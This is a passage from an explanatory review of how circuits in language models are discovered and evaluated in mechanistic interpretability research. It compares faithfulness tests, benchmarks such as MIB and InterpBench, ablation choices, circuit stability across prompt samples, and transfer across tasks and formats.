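- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and then remove one of the new connections.

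They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
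| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The discovered circuits still did far better than random ones, so they have some value even though they failed. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections barely changed how well they approximated the model.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.4 on half of the prompts and 1.6 on the other half would pass, because it outscores the model exactly half the time. One that always scores slightly below the model would fail, even though it is a much better approximation. Passing is also weak evidence when there are few inputs, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a small sample may not be enough to reject it.

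### Causal scrubbing

A circuit usually comes with an explanation of what its parts do, which none of these tests examines. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests the explanation by replacing activations wherever it implies that the replacement should make no difference. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe two conditions:

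1. If the explanation treats two values of an activation as equivalent, swapping them should not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats an activation as irrelevant, replacing it with any value that occurs on ordinary inputs should not affect performance.

Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron in the counting network signals only whether there are more than five shapes. By the first condition, replacing its value on a six-shape image with its value on a nine-shape image should not change the network's answer. If the answer moves towards 9, the neuron carries more information than she claimed.

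The full method is often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers of similar ability. One circuit, which selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

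Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The circuits met the first condition for some tasks, but not reliably. In early experiments, the second condition was much harder to meet than the test they relied on, which fixes everything outside the circuit at its average value.

They argue that this easier test is still informative. Average values may put the network into an unusual state, but that matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, in which case it should usually lower the score. They also found that ablating each circuit while leaving the rest of the network running severely damaged performance.

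Mean ablation can reveal components that behave the same way on both prompts of a pair, which patching can miss. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts use the same variable name. Patching between these prompts could therefore miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

However, their score measures how well the circuit does the task after they rescale its output, not how closely it agrees with the full network.

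For one task, they also tested the explanation by predicting mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. According to their explanation, it detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A long list should dilute the signal, causing the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is good evidence for the averaging step, because the prediction was tested on the intact network, with inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

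### Models whose mechanism is known

For most networks, the correct circuit is unknown, so researchers cannot compare a discovered circuit with it. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers whose circuits are known. Its training method starts with an algorithm, assigns each step to particular components, and trains the network until swapping activations has the effects that the algorithm predicts. It also penalises any effect of the other components on the output.

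On these models, ACDC found the true circuits much more accurately than earlier methods that learn masks, and there was no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. *InterpBench* presents the collection as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on these small models is unlikely to succeed on the largest ones. Success is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on an ordinary language model, because nothing forces such a model to divide its work so neatly among components.

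### A shared benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods on the same data. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A hidden test set makes it harder to tune a method to the data, and its IOI examples use names and objects that are not in the public data.

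In the circuit track, each method has to produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. With $C_k$ as the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, MIB computes two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. Methods score well on it by finding the components that help with the task, so it can go well above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. It increases when faithfulness is either above or below 1, so 0 is best. CMD is therefore the better score for judging whether a circuit reproduces what the model does.

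The table below shows CMD for three combinations of model and task. The last column uses a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a method ranks a connection inside that circuit above one outside it, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | CMD: GPT-2 small, IOI | CMD: Qwen2.5, IOI | CMD: Llama 3.1, colours | Known circuit recovered |
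|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over CPR and CMD, but it was not the best at recovering the known circuit. Patching each connection individually measures its effect exactly, but this method did worse than chance at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that it ignores the combined effects of connections.

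These areas give little weight to small circuits. Sizes up to 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range, and sizes above 50% make up half. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections and everything with 5% or more, its CMD at the sizes MIB uses would be about 0.03, which would match several of the best results for GPT-2 small. Researchers usually want the smallest circuits, so individual points on the faithfulness curve are more informative than the total area.

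In the second track, researchers propose where a model stores a variable and test the proposal by swapping the variable's value. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS did best overall. For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases on average across layers and 65% at the best layer, so it located this variable only partly.

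*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several search methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 small on IOI to 2.43, from 2.30 for the best earlier method. Another team removed connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the data was resampled. This gave some of the best CMD scores, such as 0.02 for GPT-2 small on IOI. For Llama 3.1 on the colour questions, however, its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used.

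The only team in the variable track added nonlinear functions to DAS. This raised average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country. Arad and colleagues caution that the gain may come from the extra flexibility, so the result still needs the usual checks against untrained networks and rival algorithms.

More recently, Seth and colleagues built their toolkit to report six checks on a circuit instead of one faithfulness score, because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

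### How the replacement changes the task

Miller and colleagues had raised this problem in 2024. They listed six choices behind a faithfulness score:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything else

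They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The choice of replacement activations partly determines what the circuit has to do. Suppose a researcher tests a counting circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from images that have the same black area as the input but a different count. Components that measure only area can then stay outside the circuit, because their values are still correct. If she uses activations from blank images instead, the circuit also has to compute the area. The same circuit could therefore pass the first test and fail the second without either result being wrong.

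Two tests that sound equivalent can also differ. One runs the network on a clean input and corrupts everything outside the circuit, so that clean information can reach the output only through the circuit. The other runs it on a corrupted input and restores the circuit's components to their clean values, which they then send along all their outgoing connections, including ones outside the circuit.

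Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit. This leaves open whether scores computed the same way for two circuits can at least show which is better.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this directly. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so neither could win by keeping more of the network. For each circuit, they computed a faithfulness score $F$ on 100 prompts, usually from the KL divergence, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. On 100 other prompts, they measured $Q$, the share of cases in which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of cases in which the circuit chose a later year.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the other one, the score misranks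 the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They always measured $Q$ by resampling, which means replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt. For $F$, they tried resampling, mean values and zeros.

The first experiment involved no search. Geng and colleagues started with published circuits for four tasks and known circuits from ten *InterpBench* models. They replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit with others chosen at random, keeping the size the same. For pairs of these altered circuits, the results on the published tasks were:

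| Task | Resampling: misranked (%) | Mean values: misranked (%) | Zeros: misranked (%) | Average loss in $Q$ with zeros (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 | 25.5 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 | 25.5 |

The last column shows how much worse the preferred circuit was, on average, in the misranked pairs. With zeros on Greater-Than, the score misranked more than half of the pairs, and by a large margin on average. The misranking rates on the *InterpBench* models varied more, from 0.7% to 16.3% with resampling and from 8.4% to 70.2% with zeros.

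They then ran four search methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits found by the same method. On the four published tasks, the share of misranked pairs was:

| Search method | Resampling (%) | Mean values (%) | Zeros (%) | Average loss in $Q$ with resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.9 |
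| Learned connection masks | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 2.0 |

With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. EAP-IG had the highest rate. This seems partly due to its circuits being so similar in quality. On Greater-Than, for instance, their average $Q$ was 99.7%, which leaves little difference for a score to detect. The problem also occurs with metrics other than KL divergence. Over all four methods, resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the difference in probability.

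Geng and colleagues explain that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Those inputs may never occur in the full network, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work on them. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who expect unusual values to mostly lower a circuit's score. Both could be right if unusual values lower every circuit's score but lower the better circuit's score more.

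To test the explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the preferred circuit was worse by at least 0.5 points and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the full network, without changing either circuit. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals to restore, and counted the pair as repaired only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring signals repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling.

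The number 96 probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Some selections restored 80% of the eligible groups of signals, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may carry the answer itself. With 50 attempts per pair, some close rankings may also reverse by luck, so it would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. The 60 pairs they could repair by restoring only about 5% of the groups are better evidence. These repairs typically changed the inputs to a single component.

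### Whether the yardstick is any better

An obvious objection is that $Q$ is itself the result of an intervention. Geng and colleagues call a circuit better when its $Q$ is higher. For every task except Greater-Than, a higher $Q$ means that the circuit matches the full model's answers more often under resampling. But resampling also alters the conditions under which the circuit's components work. Geng and colleagues admit that $Q$ measures behaviour and cannot show that a circuit is the actual mechanism.

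The objection matters most when comparing the three kinds of replacement, because $Q$ itself uses resampling, which gives resampling an advantage. Mean values and zeros have higher misranking rates, which shows that they often disagree with resampling, but not which method is right. If $Q$ had used zeros, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

The objection is weaker when both scores use resampling, but the disagreements are also less serious. $F$ and $Q$ then differ only in what they measure and which prompts they use. For IOI, $Q$ comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so one answer changes it by a third of a point. The median loss among misranked pairs of altered circuits on the published tasks was 1 point, so many of these cases could come from chance or from the difference between comparing probabilities and comparing answers. The 333 pairs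 (out of 2,879) that lost at least 5 points are harder to explain this way.

The *InterpBench* models partly avoid this problem because their correct circuits are known without using $Q$. In one of these models, scoring with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the correct one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those altered circuits were worse by 61 points on average. This is strong evidence against scoring with zeros. Scoring with resampling misranked only 1.1% of comparisons in the same model. Across all ten models, the rate with resampling never exceeded 9.3%, and the average loss in misranked pairs was at most 0.34 points.

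Resampling therefore seems to be a good way to recognise a correct circuit, at least in small models built to contain one. It is much less reliable for choosing among several good circuits found by searching an ordinary language model, so a slightly higher faithfulness score is a weak reason to prefer one of them.

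## Whether the same circuit is found again with new samples and wordings

Whether two circuits contain the same parts is a separate question from whether each works on the other's inputs. Suppose two researchers search the same network for its counting circuit, using the same method but different images, and find faithful circuits that share only half of their connections. The network may still count in only one way, because a search may choose arbitrarily between connections that do the same work. Even if the circuits were identical, they might fail on circles or on larger images. Studies that keep the task fixed and change one thing at a time show that the two questions can have different answers.

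### Drawing the prompts again

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note that researchers choose a circuit's connections by their average scores across prompts, and treat each average as an estimate that would change with a different sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For scores from EAP, the fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

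The averages can still be useful despite a spread of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 5%. However, connections with averages close to the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change slightly.

To measure how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap, the share of connections in either circuit that are in both. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The averages below cover GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and up to three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement):

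| What changed | Mean overlap between circuits | Share of prompts where the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the original set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Oddly, redrawing the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. This is probably because a redrawn set of the same size contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, so it acts like a smaller sample. The rows also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. The table therefore can't show that wording matters less than sampling.

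Some of their circuits were also small and reproduced the model poorly. When they compared seven search settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, every IOI circuit had 12 connections or fewer and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability in such circuits is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model well. In small circuits, changing a single connection also lowers the overlap sharply. Two circuits of six connections that share five have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71.

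The results for Greater-Than are harder to dismiss because six of the seven settings produced circuits that were equally good by this measure, disagreeing with the model on about 20% of prompts. Two of those circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). One search took the median score across prompts and used activations from corrupted prompts, while the other summed the scores and used average activations.

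Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap across at least 100 redrawn sets, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also distinguish instability, which may shrink with more data or better estimates, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit.

An earlier study by Méloux and colleagues (2025) found non-identifiability in small networks. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise it, the researchers listed every valid explanation of networks that computed simple logical functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Sampling noise can't explain this result, because the search was exhaustive.

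### What counts as overlap

An overlap figure also depends on what the researcher compares. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a version that has 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The same difficulty arises when comparing circuits found with different samples.

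Sheng and Fu ranked the attention heads in each model by their number of connections in the circuit and compared the top ten. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.666, but most of this came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the program ranked tied heads in the order it listed them, which favoured the same heads in both models. If every head had tied, the overlap would have been perfect. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so the original figure is weak evidence that the models rely on many of the same heads.

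Comparing groups of similar connections gave an overlap of 0.163. Groups drawn at random, with higher-scoring groups more likely to be chosen, gave 0.155, so there was little sign of a shared circuit here either.

A fixed threshold for overlap, such as 0.8, means little unless the researcher also reports the overlap expected by chance. Repeating the search on the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, but in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size already overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

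### Circuits for common and rare words

Even a real difference in structure may not affect what circuits do. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which only the frequency of the words changed. Each prompt contains five words, the target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word.

They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands. For each condition, they drew three samples and ran ACDC on each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits, which they also tested on the other conditions:

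| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on the circuit's own condition (%) | Accuracy on other conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. Two searches on the same band already produce very different circuits, however, and changing the band increases the difference only slightly. A researcher who ran one search per band could mistake this variation between searches for evidence that Pythia-1.4B copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Circuits also lose only 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, on average, when tested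 on other conditions.

The connections that matter for accuracy seem to be largely shared across conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. By contrast, only 1% to 2% of the connections specific to one band appeared in all three searches on that band.

In another experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. These figures need caution because, in all five models, the gain on the same band equals the entire gap between the common connections and the full circuit, yet the researchers also report that band-specific connections close almost none of that gap. They may have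 added every remaining connection in the band's circuit, including some that other bands share, which would make the good transfer less surprising. The tests of whole circuits don't have this problem.

Circuits transferred better in one direction than in the other, however. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the two bands of more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which keep more connections and include most of what the others use. When they repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, but those for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

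They also swapped residual-stream vectors at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time, as it did within a band. This shows that these models represent their answers in a compatible form for rare and common words. The result is weaker evidence that the earlier computation is the same, because the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the answer may already be complete.

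### Checking that the test can find a difference

Good transfer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the test never detects separate ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that requires two separate mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether a small transformer must copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

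Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. This showed, without a circuit search, that the rules relied on different components.

The circuit search detected the difference between the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on new samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and were only 57.7% accurate on the other rule when the choice was between the two rules' answers. So the good transfer between word frequencies is unlikely to mean that the test cannot detect different mechanisms. But the two rules were unusually easy to separate, and the test might still miss differences between mechanisms that share many components.

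### Whole components or selected connections

The transfer tests keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead test at the component level, keeping every outgoing connection from a component if any of them is in the circuit. Suppose a search selects the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C. A component-level test lets A's output reach both heads, so the model can use a connection that the proposed circuit leaves out.

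In Pythia-1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy on their own. Keeping every outgoing connection from the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. Both increases are for the shared connections alone; whole circuits leave less room for improvement.

A component-level test is reasonable if the claim is that certain components are enough for the task. If the claim is about particular connections, it can make a badly incomplete circuit look faithful. It can also hide differences between circuits that connect the same components differently.

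### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A single circuit can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such cases by mixing prompts from two tasks before running the search. One pair was addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists several objects and the box each is in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes.

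They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured each circuit's faithfulness, for which 1 matches the full model:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits from the separate tasks barely work on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. The mixture circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its connections, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit and its faithfulness scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

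The large size of the circuits probably makes this easier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has roughly a million connections in this analysis, so a circuit limited to 5% of them can include about 50,000. A much tighter limit might leave too few connections to perform every task.

With EAP-IG, all ten combinations of model and task pair showed the same pattern. With plain EAP, two of nine did not, so mixing does not always happen. In one of these two, the circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had effectively found a circuit for addition alone.

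### When one task behaves like several

A single task may contain examples that the model handles differently. To look for this, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they changed the number of people in an IOI sentence, the position of the object in a list, or the wording of a sum. They paired variants that differ in one respect, searched for a circuit in each variant separately using 600 prompts, and tested each circuit on the other variant in the pair.

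They counted a transfer from variant *i* to variant *j* as a failure if

$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

where $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from variant *i* on test prompts from variant *j*. The noise allowance $\epsilon$ estimates how much a circuit's score on its own variant changes when the test prompts change. Its median was 5.6 percentage points. Across three models, the results for 136 pairs were:

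| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit can score much lower when the question changes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found using prompts that asked about the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on those prompts, but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

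Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task, and many of those pairs reuse the same circuits. The noise allowance keeps each circuit fixed and changes only the test prompts, so it doesn't cover differences between repeated searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such differences barely affected accuracy in their copying task, but that may not be true here. Comparing two circuits from the same variant would provide a better allowance.

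One-way transfer can also occur when a network uses a single mechanism. The network in the earlier example subtracts twice the number of rectangles from the black area. On images that contain only squares, there is nothing to subtract, so a search could leave out the part that detects rectangles. The resulting circuit would fail on images with rectangles, but a circuit found on those images would work on both sets. Similarly, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit in Llama for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three.

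They therefore treat the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their best evidence of different mechanisms. All seven involve IOI or entity binding.

### Telling the cases apart

The copying study shows that circuits can look different and do the same thing, while the mixing experiments show that one faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms. Overlap can't reliably distinguish these cases. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an overlap of only 0.366 but mostly worked on each other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' study, the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction had a higher median overlap, 0.45. The models and search methods differ, so these figures are not directly comparable. But even within Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both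 ways (0.54).

A circuit that mixes separate mechanisms passes faithfulness tests on the full set of prompts and on each task separately, so neither test distinguishes it from a single shared mechanism. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by dividing the inputs first, running a separate search on each part, and testing each circuit on the other part. If both circuits work on both parts, there is no evidence of separate mechanisms, however different the circuits look. If both fail on the other part, a single shared mechanism becomes much less plausible. Repeating the search within each part is also necessary, because it shows how much the results vary when the inputs are of the same kind.

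Even two-way transfer doesn't prove that there is a single mechanism, because each circuit could be large enough to include two different mechanisms. Repeating the test with smaller circuits helps to check for this.

A researcher may not know how to divide the inputs. Rai and colleagues tried grouping prompts automatically by which connections score highest on each one. In the seven pairs without transfer, this separated the variants well, and 87% to 100% of the prompts fell in groups dominated by one variant. But the circuits from these groups split clearly between the variants in only four of the seven pairs, and circuits from random groups did so in two. For pairs with some transfer, the automatic groups were not consistently better than random ones. Automatic grouping may therefore suggest where to divide a dataset, but the researcher still has to run the transfer test.

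### Stable circuits that do not transfer

Circuits that barely change between samples can still fail when the wording changes. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next. For example, a person such as "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a thing such as "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the".

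They ran EAP-IG on three samples of 500 sentence pairs in each of four models. The resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, much higher than in most of the comparisons above. But all the sentences used the same template, so the samples were very similar.

Punzo and colleagues then tested the circuits with sentences from another dataset, with names as the possible answers instead of common nouns, and with both changes together. The full model's accuracy is in brackets:

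| Model | New sentences (%) | Names as answers (%) | Both changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

Either change alone usually preserved much of the behaviour, although Qwen's circuit did badly on new sentences. With both changes, every circuit performed far worse than its full model. A new search using names found circuits with 92% to 96% accuracy that overlapped with the originals by roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The models seem to reuse some connections for names but also need others.

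This is almost the opposite of the result for the copying task, where the circuits varied between samples but worked on other words. A stable search result shows that the same kind of data leads to the same circuit, but not how far that circuit generalises.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

A change of format can also affect how well the full model performs. Language models are much less consistent than people at solving the same problem in digits (44 + 22) and in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two"). In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They asked whether models do better in words when they use the same neurons as for digits.

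For each format, they used attribution patching to rank the MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, and called the top 1% the circuit. These circuits include only neurons, not the connections between them. The scores measure each neuron's effect on the model's own answers, because scores based on the correct answers would describe a computation that the model often fails to perform.

| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
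|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – | – |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005, so all three figures are well above chance. But even an overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are shared. Thirteen models are also too few to rule out other explanations. For instance, more training on number words might raise both a model's accuracy and its overlap without one causing the other.

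Results for individual problems within each model are more persuasive. de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit neurons on each problem to measure how strongly the model used them. Higher totals were associated with correct answers, significantly in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian.

When the digit neurons contributed little to a problem in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed a lot, the answer was more likely to be right, but the outcome was still uncertain. One would expect this if the model needs these neurons but can still go wrong elsewhere, for example by misreading a number word or writing the result incorrectly.

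Failure is also easier to predict because it is more common. For a model with 6.8% accuracy in Italian, predicting that every answer is wrong would be correct 93% of the time. But the link between the neurons and accuracy doesn't depend on this imbalance, since it remained in Llama-3.1-8B when de Varda and colleagues selected problems so that the model answered 80% correctly in every format.

They also checked the result by patching. They gave a model a problem with its signs reversed, such as 44 − 22, and replaced the digit neurons' values with those from the original problem, 44 + 22. The patch moved the model's preference back towards the original answer more strongly on problems that the model had solved. This relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much weaker when they patched random neurons. The digit neurons therefore affect the answers, but the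 experiment doesn't show which operation they perform.

The model's uncertainty about the next token is a simpler measure than the digit neurons and can predict mistakes better. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 20.4% of the variation in whether Spanish answers were right, compared with 5.3% for the digit neurons. In English, the figures were nearly equal, at 11.9% and 11.0%. The digit neurons added some information in all three languages, but a researcher who only wants to know which answers to distrust may not need to locate a circuit.

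## Whether different tasks use different circuits

A circuit found for one task is more useful if it also explains how the model does others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model used a different circuit for every task, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. One is indirect object identification (IOI). In the other, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

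Path patching showed that both tasks rely on heads that detect a repeated word and on mover heads that copy the chosen word to the output. The tasks differ mainly in how other heads influence the mover heads. In IOI, three inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads send them information about which object the question is about.

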